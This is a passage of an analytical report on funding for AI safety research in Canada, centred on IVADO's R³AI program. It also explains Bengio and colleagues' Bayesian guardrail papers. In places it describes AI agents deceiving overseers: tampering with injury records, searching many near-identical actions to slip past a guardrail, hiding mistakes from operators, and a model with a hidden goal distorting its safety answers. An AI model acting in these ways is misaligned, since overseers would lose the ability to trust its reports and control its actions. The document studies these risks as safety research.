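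The third case is probably the most natural one to expect, because safety already has its own group and IVADO encourages successful groups to continue. In that case, the group's 1.6 percent share of the grant is three years of its funding divided by seven years of funding for the whole program. Per year, the group would receive C$650,000, or about 3.7 percent of the grant's annual average of C$17.8 million. Adding the estimated C$1 million from the first round would bring the group's total to C$2.95 million, or 2.4 percent of the grant.

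Under IVADO's guideline, 78 percent of the annual C$650,000, or C$507,000, would go to salaries and professional services. Another 10 percent, or C$65,000, is for equipment, including computers. The remaining C$78,000 covers travel, publishing, networking and supplies. Teams may depart from these proportions if they justify it, but a group that followed them could not afford many large experiments without computing time from a university, Mila or another partner.

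IVADO suggests teams of four to eight researchers. At the maximum funding level, each researcher would receive between about C$81,000 and C$163,000 a year, from which they would pay their students and staff. The present safety group has 15 members, so an equal split would give each only about C$43,000 a year. The next group may therefore be smaller, or may fund only some of its members. At least a tenth of the budget has to support the involvement of early-career researchers.

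These figures leave out several things that could make the real total larger, most importantly professors' salaries. The budget form has lines for students, postdoctoral fellows, technicians and other staff, but none for the professors who lead the research. Their universities normally pay them, so C$650,000 from IVADO can support work that costs a good deal more.

The other groups can also do research that helps safety. A language group might study whether a model follows moral rules, and a governance group might design rules for testing powerful systems. If these two groups each spent a tenth of a C$1.95 million budget on such work, they would add C$390,000 over three years. Professors, fellows and exploratory projects focused on safety could add more.

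A second group is possible because IVADO may add up to three new themes. For example, a team could propose a theme on the security of AI agents and argue that the existing safety theme does not cover that subject adequately. IVADO would have to decide whether the proposed theme was new enough.

### Other Canadian money for AI safety

By late 2026, Canada had larger sources of money for AI safety than R³AI. In its national AI strategy of June 2026, the federal government promised C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the money is for work on emerging risks, technical research and open evaluations of AI models. The C$50 million is more than 25 times what one R³AI group can receive over three years.

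The C$50 million appears to be part of a larger package. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported more than C$200 million in commitments to the safety institute and to Mila, Amii and Vector, Canada's three main AI institutes. Those three work on all kinds of AI, so the whole package can't be counted as safety funding.

CIFAR, which runs the safety institute's research program, awards grants closer in size to R³AI's. It announced ten new projects in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In February 2026, it committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, an international effort led by the United Kingdom. Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Together, the four can receive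 up to C$660,000 a year, almost exactly as much as one R³AI safety group at its maximum funding.

One advantage of the Alignment Project over R³AI is access to computing. When Canada joined in July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) described grant funding of up to C$1.8 million and dedicated computing for experiments that universities usually can't run. An R³AI group with about C$65,000 a year for equipment has no comparable computing in its budget.

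CIFAR's later projects reflect a broad view of safety. One uses the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace to develop Indigenous-led governance of AI, and another applies economic theory to the democratic alignment of language models. R³AI could fund similar work through several of its groups. But CIFAR chose these projects in a program about safety, so outsiders can identify them as safety spending without searching through ten themes, as they would have to for R³AI.

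The largest new funding is for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio started in June 2025. LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system without goals or memory that could serve as a check on other AI models. It had about US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by that August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In early 2026, the federal government signed a letter of intent to support it, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

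On 16 September 2026, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Part of the money will fund an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). The full amount would be about 2.4 times the entire R³AI grant and more than 150 times the maximum for one R³AI group.

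These organizations use their money differently, so a larger amount doesn't mean an organization is more valuable. LawZero is a single laboratory with an expensive system to build, and it may get less than the maximum of C$300 million. R³AI mostly funds university researchers and students, who can pursue several ideas and publish their work. Some may later work at LawZero or the safety institute. Those two are still the first places to look for where Canada's AI safety money is going. A safety group with C$650,000 a year is useful but is a small part of the national effort.

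Since others now fund safety research, IVADO could argue that it doesn't need a larger safety budget. That argument has some merit for expensive experiments, but it is weaker for early or unfashionable ideas, which benefit from having more than one funder. For example, if a researcher doubts that an AI without goals is the right approach, LawZero is unlikely to be the best place to apply.

### What did R³AI's money cause?

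Other funders are growing and often support the same people as R³AI, which makes it harder to tell what R³AI achieves. Bengio co-leads R³AI's safety group, founded LawZero and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project. LawZero began inside Mila, according to the institute's *Canada’s national AI strategy*, and several R³AI researchers also belong to Mila.

The same problem exists inside R³AI, because its groups share so many members. In IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024), the safety group named four groups it planned to work with: machine learning, language, molecules and materials, and governance. Funding for a paper on safer language models could come from any of three budgets, or from all of them.

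The overlap will continue under the new rules. A researcher may lead or co-lead only one group but can receive money from others as a co-investigator. IVADO also wants teams to find other funding so their work can continue after IVADO's support ends. This is sensible, but it means successful groups will usually have mixed funding.

Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to detect false explanations from a language model. R³AI's safety group and CIFAR each pay half of the student's salary, the university pays the supervisor, and Mila provides the computers. All four can truthfully include the discovery in their annual reports, so a reader who adds up the discoveries in those reports will count it four times.

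Even if it is counted only once, R³AI's effect depends on what would have happened without its half of the salary. R³AI may have made little difference if the supervisor could easily have found the money elsewhere, but it may deserve much of the credit if the student would otherwise have taken a job at a bank, even though it paid only a small part of the cost.

IVADO requires researchers to acknowledge its support and CFREF's in their publications. These acknowledgements are the best public way to find work that R³AI helped pay for, and much better evidence of funding than a researcher's name on a membership list. But they do not normally include amounts, and they cannot show whether the work would have gone ahead without the funding.

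A small grant can also lead to a much larger one. IVADO's annual report describes an earlier project on molecules and materials that Bengio helped lead. Université de Montréal built on that work to win C$21 million in 2024 for a faster way to discover antibiotics. IVADO may deserve some credit for that, but the project came from an older IVADO funding program, so the C$21 million shouldn't count as a result of the new research groups.

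IVADO will have much of the information needed to show how much of its money goes to safety research. Applicants have to state how much each researcher will receive, and the groups will submit scientific reports and statements of expenses every year. If IVADO published spending by project and named the other funders, readers could see that amount, but they would still have to judge what would have happened without IVADO's money.

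The program's effect on safety research may be easiest to trace through new professors. If a university created a post because R³AI offered C$300,000 in start-up support, the professor's later work on safety could clearly be credited to the program. Even then, someone would have to check that the university had not planned to hire the same person anyway.

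## The safety group and a count of safety projects across the program

IVADO publishes little about its safety spending, but it publishes the titles and leaders of its research groups' projects. The safety group lists 12 projects, and the four other groups closest to the subject list another 54. Only one of these 66 projects is clearly about deception, loss of control or catastrophic harm. A wider definition that includes other harmful behavior and the interpretability and reliability of advanced models brings the total to 16, six of them from outside the safety group.

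### What the safety group studies

The group aims to develop safe and reliable AI agents. According to its IVADO page, *Accelerating Safe AI*, companies release large language models (LLMs) far faster than researchers can study their safety. The group's three lines of research are unsafe behavior, interpretability, and settings where several AI agents interact.

The work on unsafe behavior covers biases that models learn from their training data, weaknesses in agents that use the web, and mistakes by agents that act in the physical world. One question is whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, makes the answers too similar. Another is whether a system can estimate the risk that a query will trick it, and reject the query if the risk is too high. The stricter the cutoff for risk, the more innocent queries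 the system would reject.

The group is trying two approaches to interpretability. The first is to explain existing models, partly by improving the explanations they give of their own answers. In October 2024, the group proposed training a second neural network to check whether a first one's explanations were consistent. That would catch some false explanations, but it could miss false ones that are consistent. The second approach is to build models that people can understand from the start, such as "symbolic" models, which express what they have learned in explicit rules or equations.

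The multi-agent work starts from the fact that AI agents can each behave sensibly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose an office has two meeting rooms, and two AI assistants each reserve one for the whole day in case their manager needs it. Neither has broken a rule, but nobody else can hold a meeting. The group wants to test how agents negotiate and whether they exploit or manipulate one another, and to find out how to train them to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit.

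### From four lines of research to three

In October 2024, the group presented plans for four lines of research. Two dealt with interpretability, one with explaining "black-box" systems and the other with learning symbolic models of the world. The group has since merged these two. The other two have kept their names, so the change is mostly a reorganization of the same work.

The merger made one approach less prominent. The 2024 plan devoted a full line to finding many possible symbolic explanations of the same data and working out how probable each one is. The current description mentions symbolic models only as an example, although two projects on the subject remain on the list. The plan also included a now-dated question about what the group could learn from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had come out a month earlier.

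The people doing the work have changed more than the topics. The 2024 slides, which IVADO published after the meeting, divide the four lines into 11 objectives and put a co-leader's initials beside nine. Bengio's are beside six, Pal's beside two and Sridhar's beside two, including one shared with Bengio. On the current project list, Bengio and Sridhar each appear twice and Pal three times. Courville, who is not a co-leader, appears four times, more than anyone else. The group therefore seems to depend less on Bengio than its first plan suggested, though the lists don't show how much time each person gives.

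### Short-term harms and catastrophic ones

The group's stated challenges include a growing risk of "catastrophic harms" as AI systems become more like agents. It expects that future agents may deceive and manipulate people, and already sees signs of this. Yet its first line of research, on unsafe behavior, focuses on "short-term harms", wording that has not changed since October 2024.

Work on short-term harms can still help with larger ones. If a scammer takes over a shopping agent today, a customer may lose a few hundred dollars. The same weakness would matter much more in an agent that ran part of a power grid, and a good defence might protect both agents. But deception by the system itself is a different problem. A filter that blocks a scammer's instructions would not reveal that an agent was hiding its own mistakes from the grid's operators.

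The work on interpretability and negotiation could help detect deception, but neither focuses on that. Only one of the 12 current projects is plainly about deception.

### The 12 safety projects

IVADO gives only titles and leaders for these projects. The table's questions for the first seven projects come from the matching parts of the 2024 plan, and those for the other five are interpretations of the titles.

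| Project | Leaders | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating LLM biases | Gauthier Gidel, Aaron Courville | Does training make answers too similar, and when would a model break a social norm? |
| Vulnerabilities in web agents | Gidel, Courville, Chris Pal, Siva Reddy | Why are agents so easy to attack, and can they detect an attack? |
| Robust autonomous agents | Courville, Pal | How can an agent, such as a simulated car, behave well in situations it has never met? |
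| Improving the faithfulness of LLM self-explanations | Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh, Pal | When can people trust a model's explanation of its own answer? |
| Generative models for symbolic models | Christian Gagné, Dhanya Sridhar, Yoshua Bengio | Can AI find several compact explanations and judge how likely each one is? |
| Efficient posterior inference | Siamak Ravanbakhsh, Bengio | Can symmetries in a problem make those probabilities easier to work out? |
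| Robust multi-agent learning | Audrey Durand, Sridhar, Courville | How can agents learn to cooperate without letting others exploit them? |
| Visualizing DNN explainability tools | Nora Boulahia-Cuppens | How can pictures help people understand deep neural networks (DNNs)? |
| Transparent Instruments in Data Sensification for Interpretability | Tegan Maharaj | Can turning data into something people see, hear or touch make AI easier to understand? |
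| Statistical Guarantees for Interpretable LLMs Reasoning | Pascal Germain | Can mathematics limit how often a model's reasoning goes wrong? |
| AI "scheming" replication | David Krueger | Do earlier findings of AI systems hiding their aims hold up when someone repeats the experiments? |
| Graph-based Reasoning for Safer AI Systems | Reihaneh Rabbany | Can reasoning over networks of linked information make AI safer? |

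The last five projects have one leader each, and most do not correspond closely to anything in the 2024 plan, so the group probably added them later. Krueger, a professor at Université de Montréal, leads the group's only project that is plainly about deception. He is the only project leader who is neither a co-leader of the group nor on its list of researchers.

### The machine learning and language groups

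The machine learning group has the agenda closest to the safety group's. According to IVADO's *Machine Learning*, the group wants agents that can interact, avoid exploitation and find solutions that benefit others as well as themselves. The group's four lines of research cover the foundations of such systems, algorithms for cooperation, communication between agents, and agents' models of their surroundings, including what other agents believe and intend.

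One of its methods is "opponent shaping", in which an agent considers how its actions will change what another agent learns. Suppose two delivery companies use AI agents to book hours at a shared loading dock. If one agent always gives way, the other will learn to take the best hours, but if it gives way only when the other does too, both can learn to take turns.

Cooperation between agents can harm others, though. If the same two agents set delivery prices, they might learn to keep both prices high, and customers would pay more. The group says it wants agents to balance self-interest with social good, but researchers have to decide whose good to measure before they can reward it in training.

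The group also wants to make agents more capable. It hopes to produce "generalist" systems that can quickly help people with any task, and one of its projects is on such agents for planning and robotics. A more capable robot might be safer because it makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could also do more damage, so the count below excludes projects that aim only to improve performance.

One of the language group's five themes is explicitly about safety. IVADO's *Natural Language Processing* lists interpretability and safety alongside adaptation to new fields and cultures, models made of separate parts, models that draw on outside sources of knowledge, and Indigenous and other languages with few digital texts. Some of the other themes may also help safety. For example, a model that looks up a drug's dose in a current database is easier to correct than one that learned an old dose during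 training.

None of the language group's project titles refers to its aim of building systems that follow moral principles. The closest project is on making machine-learning models more interpretable and trustworthy. This might show whether a model had followed a principle, but it would not give the model any principles to follow.

### Three ways to count

The count covers the safety, machine learning, language, governance and ethics groups. It uses three definitions of safety-relevant research, and each one includes everything in the one before it:

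- **Narrow:** deception by AI systems, loss of control over them, or catastrophic harm.
- **Middle:** also other harmful behavior by advanced models, and their interpretability and reliability.
- **Broad:** also fairness, governance, and the robustness of AI in practical uses.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the count of clear cases, and the number in parentheses includes the doubtful ones as well. The language group lists 11 entries, but two are teams on the same project, so it has 10 projects here.

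| Group | Projects | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 1 (2) | 10 (12) | 10 (12) |
| Machine learning | 18 | 0 (1) | 2 (7) | 5 (9) |
| Language | 10 | 0 (0) | 2 (5) | 4 (8) |
| Governance | 14 | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 6 (11) |
| Ethics | 12 | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 4 (10) |
| Total | 66 | 1 (5) | 16 (28) | 29 (50) |
| Share | | 2% (8%) | 24% (42%) | 44% (76%) |

The count depends more on the definition of a safety project than on the doubtful cases. The narrow definition with every doubtful project included still gives a lower count than the middle definition with none, and the same is true of the middle and broad definitions. Two people could agree on what every project studies, yet one could put the share of safety projects at 2 percent and the other at 44 percent.

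The middle definition is probably the most useful for judging R³AI's support for AI safety. The narrow one excludes research on hijacked agents and false explanations, which most safety researchers would want to include. The broad one includes a worthwhile project on governing AI in health care that might have gone ahead in much the same form even if nobody had worried about advanced AI.

The shares apply only to these five groups. If the other five had as many projects and none met the middle definition, the share for all ten would fall by half, to 12 percent. The machine learning list also includes seven projects from 2024–2025. Leaving them out would barely change the middle share, which would be 14 of 59, but it would remove both of the group's clear cases. The group's newer projects are mostly about how agents communicate and cooperate, and their connection to safety is less certain.

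### The doubtful cases

Four projects might meet the narrow definition. The safety group's work on graph-based reasoning is meant to produce "safer" AI, but the danger is not specified. The machine learning group's project on negotiation between web agents may cover deception, because that group studies manipulation as part of its research on communication. The other two, one on rare events and one on alignment under pressure, could each cover catastrophic or deceptive behavior, but neither topic appears in their titles.

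Under the middle definition, 12 projects are doubtful, including two from the safety group. Faster methods for calculating probabilities may help people build understandable AI, but they are useful in almost any science. Turning data into sounds or textures might help people understand a dataset without learning much about a model.

Five more of the 12 are from the machine learning group. They deal with agents that nudge one another, explanations that encourage cooperation, decisions about whom to trust, hidden adversaries, and tests of how well language models understand the world. All five could make agents more reliable, or just better at winning games and finishing tasks.

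The language group adds three doubtful cases, two on modular models and one on external knowledge stores. One of the modular-model projects would force a model's text to obey fixed constraints as it writes, which would count as safety work if the constraint kept a patient's name out of a report but not if it set the number of syllables in a line of poetry. The last two doubtful cases are a governance project on people who trust AI too much and an ethics project on generative AI and culture.

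The broad definition has the most doubtful cases, 21, because fairness and governance have no obvious limits. One is the ethics group's project on the representation of women in AI laboratories. More varied teams might notice harms that others miss, but the project is about the people who build AI, not how the systems behave. By contrast, the count leaves out a project that uses AI to reconnect Huron-Wendat legends with the places in them, because its purpose is cultural and its title mentions no danger from AI.

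### Safety work in the other groups

Six projects outside the safety group clearly meet the middle definition.

| Project | Group | Leaders | Connection to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing Task Misspecification in RL through LLM Priors | Machine learning | Pierre-Luc Bacon, Doina Precup, Erick Delage | Deals with systems that pursue a badly stated goal |
| Communication and negotiation among web agents | Machine learning | Courville, Pal, Gidel, Reddy | Studies agents that may exploit or manipulate others |
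| Improving the interpretability and trustworthiness of ML models | Language | Laurent Charlin, Aishwarya Agrawal, Chandar, Amal Zouaq, Courville, Pal | Tries to explain what models do |
| Trustworthy and Transparent Decision Support with Large Language Models | Language | Sreenath Madathil, Reddy | Measures how uncertain a model is and tells the user |
| A Unified Statistical Framework for Quantifying Rare Event Risks for Language Models | Governance | Bei Jiang | Estimates the chance of unusual failures |
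| Éthique sous pression ("Ethics under pressure") | Ethics | Jean-Sébastien Dessureault | Develops scenarios and measures for testing alignment |

The first project is about technical alignment, although its title does not use the word. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The title suggests that the researchers will use a language model's existing knowledge to compensate for badly chosen rewards. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for every piece of rubbish it picks up might tip over a bin to find more, and a language model could probably predict that the robot's owner would object.

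Rare events are a serious problem for testing language models. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching it. If the test found no failures, it would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion conversations, the model would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times. Jiang's project at the University of Alberta therefore addresses a problem central to AI safety, even though IVADO lists it under governance.

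The ethics project deals with another weakness of ordinary tests. A chatbot might refuse to help an engineer hide a cracked beam, but agree when the engineer says that 200 people will lose their jobs if the bridge closes. The chatbot would do well on a test that included only the first request. Dessureault, at Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, plans scenarios and explainable measures for testing alignment, according to the project's full title as listed by IVADO.

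Both projects probably came from small competitions run by the groups themselves. The governance group's call was open to professors at any Canadian university who did not belong to an IVADO research group, and it was for new projects, not additions to old ones (IVADO, 2025). The ethics group had similar rules but limited its second call to Quebec universities (IVADO, 2025). Jiang and Dessureault each lead a project alone from a university outside the consortium, which is consistent with these rules.

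If so, the program could lose some safety research when these internal calls end in 2027. An outsider with a good idea will have to join a group before the group applies. Professors from other Canadian universities can still receive money as team members, but they will need to know the people forming a team early enough to join.

### What a project count leaves out

A count gives small and large projects the same weight. In June 2025, the language group offered C$100,000 in total for up to four one-year projects, with at most C$25,000 each. Interpretability and safety were among the eligible themes (IVADO, 2025). The ethics group's second call offered up to C$40,000 per project. The same lists include much larger teams, such as eight professors working on adapting language models to new fields. If one safety project received C$25,000 and one other project received C$250,000, safety would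 account for half the projects but only about 9 percent of the money.

Overlap between projects also complicates the count. The same four professors lead the safety group's project on weaknesses in web agents and the machine learning group's project on negotiation among web agents. These may be separate studies with separate students, or two parts of one effort. Counting both as safety projects could overstate the amount of safety work.

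The lists also leave out work from other parts of the program. New professors, postdoctoral fellows and exploratory projects appear only if they are part of a group's project. The lists also omit the ten projects from the joint call with France. NSERC includes the safety of embedded AI (AI built into devices such as cars) among that call's subjects. The count therefore misses some safety research, and some of the projects it includes may have little to do with safety.

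The number of projects also doesn't measure their quality. Ten projects that each produced a slightly clearer diagram of a neural network might change very little, while a careful result from Krueger's replication, one project out of 66, could change how researchers interpret earlier findings about deception.

### Proposals for 2027 to 2030

The next list of projects will come from the 2027–2030 competition, and IVADO was due to choose the teams for its second stage in September 2026. At least one invited proposal almost certainly covers safety, because IVADO has to keep all ten themes and will fund only teams that reach this stage. IVADO does not name the teams on its competition page or in its answers to applicants, though, so it is not yet clear whether a safety team is among them.

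The names of the invited teams, once available, will be only a partial guide to future safety work. IVADO says teams can still change their titles and add researchers at the full-proposal stage. The projects inside each proposal will be the most useful guide, because a safety group might keep its name while moving most of its money to general work on agents, or it might add several projects like Krueger's.

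## Theory of safety guarantees and Bayesian reasoning

Two of the safety group's 12 projects, on symbolic models and posterior inference, belong to a line of theory that Bengio also pursues outside IVADO. In this theory, an AI system should consider several explanations of its data, weight each by its probability, and use them to judge whether an action is dangerous. In 2024 Bengio and six co-authors proved that a rule of this kind can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proof assumes that one of the explanations is true and that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly, which is not yet realistic outside small tests.

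### Priors, posteriors and symbolic world models

Suppose a storm has cut the power to a town, and an AI agent at the power company proposes switching a line back on. The line may be intact, have a cracked insulator, or have a cable lying on the ground. Based on past storms, the agent assigns these possibilities *prior* probabilities, meaning probabilities before it looks at new evidence, of 50, 25 and 25 percent.

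A sensor on the line then gives a normal reading. It does so 70 percent of the time when the line is intact, 50 percent when an insulator is cracked, and 10 percent when a cable has fallen. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives scores of 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025. Dividing each score by their total, 0.5, gives *posterior* probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, which take the evidence into account.

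A *symbolic world model* sets out a theory explicitly, as a diagram of causes or as rules such as "a fallen cable is dangerous only when the current is on". An engineer can read the model and correct a bad rule, which is much harder to do with the billions of numbers inside a neural network. IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* criticizes language models for routinely making up facts and showing no convincing signs of a coherent model of the world.

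In its October 2024 plan, the group uses human reasoning as a guide because, according to IVADO, people seem to prefer compact explanations and can consider several at once. The group also plans to study how to include causes that nobody observes directly, and whether symmetries could reduce the uncertainty. For example, if a line has 40 identical insulators and it does not matter which one is cracked, the system can treat 40 theories as one.

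### How GFlowNets sample explanations

Calculating every posterior is easy with three theories, but the number of theories grows very quickly. There are about 4 quintillion ways to connect just ten variables in a causal diagram without loops. The group wants to use generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build explanations piece by piece and to produce each one as often as its probability warrants. For the power line, a GFlowNet would work like this:

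1. It starts with an empty explanation and chooses between "intact" and "damaged". If it chooses "damaged", it then chooses between "cracked insulator" and "fallen cable".
2. Each finished explanation has a score, its prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Multiplied by 1,000 for convenience, the scores are 350, 125 and 25.
3. The scores act like litres of water flowing through branching pipes. Of the 500 litres at the start, 350 flow to "intact" and 150 to "damaged", where they divide into 125 and 25.
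4. At each branch, the network chooses at random in proportion to the flow. It chooses "damaged" 30 percent of the time, and from there "fallen cable" one time in six. Together that makes 5 percent, the correct posterior.

In a real problem, nobody knows the flows in advance, so the network starts with guesses. It builds explanations, calculates their scores, and adjusts the guesses until the flow into every junction equals the flow out and the flow reaching each complete explanation equals its score. If adding the same parts in different orders produces the same explanation, the flows from those routes add up. The network never has to add up the scores of all possible explanations, the step that makes exact calculation so slow.

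A search for the single best explanation would return "intact" every time. A well-trained GFlowNet returns "fallen cable" about once in 20 samples, which matters for safety because the less likely explanation is the dangerous one. It can still miss rarer dangers, because a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

Programs other than R³AI also support this kind of work. CIFAR lists a Bengio project on sampling hidden explanations from language models. The project was to receive C$100,000, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

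### A rule for rejecting dangerous actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. It proposes looking for theories that are both pessimistic and plausible. Relying on what most theories predict could miss a danger that only the true theory predicts. Always relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action.

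The preprint has no acknowledgements section, so it credits neither IVADO nor CFREF. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) later published it under the same title at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper is best treated as background to the safety group's agenda, not as a result of R³AI.

The paper's two main rules both assume that the theories are countable, that the true theory is among them and has a prior probability above zero, and that harm either happens or does not.

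The single-theory rule also needs independent observations from a source that does not change, and no two theories may make identical predictions about them. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate.

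The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most probable one with enough data. The chosen theory's posterior is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and the rule can fail before that point. If the posteriors were 70, 29.9 and 0.1 percent, the rule would choose the cracked insulator and underestimate the danger of a cable that was on the ground.

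The shortlist rule also works when observations depend on one another, as they do for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. It has four steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior, with the most probable first.
2. Go down the list, keeping a running total of the posteriors. Shortlist a theory if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of the total so far, including itself.
3. Find the highest harm probability on the shortlist.
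4. Reject the action if that probability is above a chosen limit.

The guarantee depends on α and on δ, the chance of failure that the user will accept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk does not exceed the estimate at any time or for any action. This works because evidence is unlikely to push the true theory's posterior far below its prior. For example, if the prior is 25 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior never falls below 1.25 percent.

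The table applies both rules to the power line. "Harm" means that someone is injured when the current comes back on.

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm | Fraction of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line intact | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| Cracked insulator | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.26 |
| Fallen cable | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 2.3 percent. The single-theory rule picks the fallen cable, which has the largest product, and gives an estimate of 40 percent. To have 95 percent confidence in the shortlist rule whichever theory is true, the company needs to set α below 0.0125, which is 5 percent of the smallest prior. All three theories then make the shortlist, and the estimate is again 40 percent. If the company set α at 0.1, the fallen cable would drop off the shortlist and the estimate would be only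 1 percent.

### What caution costs

If the company rejects any action with a risk above 5 percent, it could switch the line on using the average but not using the cautious estimate. If the posteriors are accurate, about 98 of every 100 rejections like this one will prevent no injury, and each will leave the town without power for longer.

The case for caution therefore depends on doubt about the posteriors. If they are reliable, the company can weigh a 2.3 percent risk of injury against the danger of leaving homes without heat. If they are unreliable, using the 40 percent figure protects against having dismissed the fallen cable too easily. That figure also shows that a crew should check for a fallen cable. Once they rule it out, the cautious estimate drops to 1 percent and the company can restore power.

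In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested the two rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determined the average payouts, which made 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a certain threshold made the machine explode, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns and compared the rules with a guardrail that used the average risk and with one that was given the true theory.

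The shortlist rule rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The single-theory rule was about as cautious as the shortlist rule with a low α, although the test violated the single-theory rule's assumptions about the data.

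This result is discouraging for practical use because, with 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the agent can do very little at values that low. The paper lists overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could show the agent harmless ways to act.

### Calculating the probabilities

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the experiments as toy settings where exact calculation is possible. A larger system would have to approximate, and drawing up the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posteriors. The 2024 paper proposes training neural networks in advance to do most of this work, and cites earlier successes with causal diagrams and language models. It also warns that an agent might learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate. For example, an agent that proposes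 10,000 slightly different actions may find one that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design, a version of the Scientist AI system that LawZero is trying to build. The paper lists nine affiliations, including LawZero, Université de Montréal and Mila but not IVADO, and it too is best read as background to R³AI.

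In this design, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate posterior probabilities, and an Explainer proposes a few relevant statements for the Predictor to reason through. When approximation errors may be large, the system can leave a wider safety margin or decline to answer. Bengio and colleagues also argue that such errors do not give the Predictor a motive to influence events, because its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. This argument addresses the fear of hidden goals but not ordinary mistakes from too little data or computing power, which the paper excludes from its guarantee.

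The 2026 guardrail instead uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which approximates the average across theories, and compares the risk of acting with the risk of withholding an answer. For the power line, it would start from a 2.3 percent risk of harm rather than 40 percent. If leaving the power off carried a 2 percent risk, switching it on would look only slightly worse. This approach would avoid many needless rejections, but it gives up the extra protection for cases where the average is wrong.

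### Defining harm

Under the 2024 approach, developers would need data that contain information about harm, but not a complete written definition of it. The paper leaves producing those data to future work.

The theories "someone was injured" and "someone recorded an injury" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so an agent could make its record look safer by interfering with the injury reports. According to the 2024 paper, however, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist until the recording first fails. If the theory about real injuries also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

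The 2026 design is meant to keep claims separate from facts. If a forum post says that fallen power lines are harmless, the training data record only that someone wrote this. The system treats the claim as a hypothesis and compares it with other evidence. This should stop it from repeating popular mistakes, but the paper gives only requirements for the sorting process, not a finished method. It also does not guarantee that the system would answer moral questions correctly, which matters when people disagree about what counts as harm.

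### When every theory is wrong

The 2024 guarantees can fail if the true theory is not among those the system considers. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased toward heads and the other that it is equally biased toward tails. As the tosses continue, the system becomes almost certain of one wrong theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

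As a partial solution for independent data, the paper suggests relying on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can fit almost all the data and still be wrong about a rare danger. For example, a model of the power grid might correctly predict 999 ordinary days but fail to predict the day a cable falls.

The 2026 paper still requires a correct theory among the candidates, but it allows far more of them. They can be written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so every known scientific model should fit. This makes it more plausible that the truth is on the list. But shorter theories get much higher priors, which would make the 2024 shortlist rule harder to use. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory 100 bits longer has a prior about 10³⁰ times smaller. The rule's α would have to shrink by the same factor, and the shortlist could become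 enormous.

### The 2026 safety bound

The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

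Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. To help a harmful plan succeed, a Predictor would have to give many false reassurances that fit together, and few random networks would do that. Training would not directly favour those networks because it does not reward real-world outcomes.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that training does not make dangerous Predictors much more common, which is a large part of what a sceptic would want proved. The paper supports this assumption with an argument rather than measurements from a trained system. It also acknowledges that a network could in principle develop a hidden goal and distort its answers about safety while giving sensible explanations. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that other people build on top of the Predictor.

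### The workshop on safety guarantees

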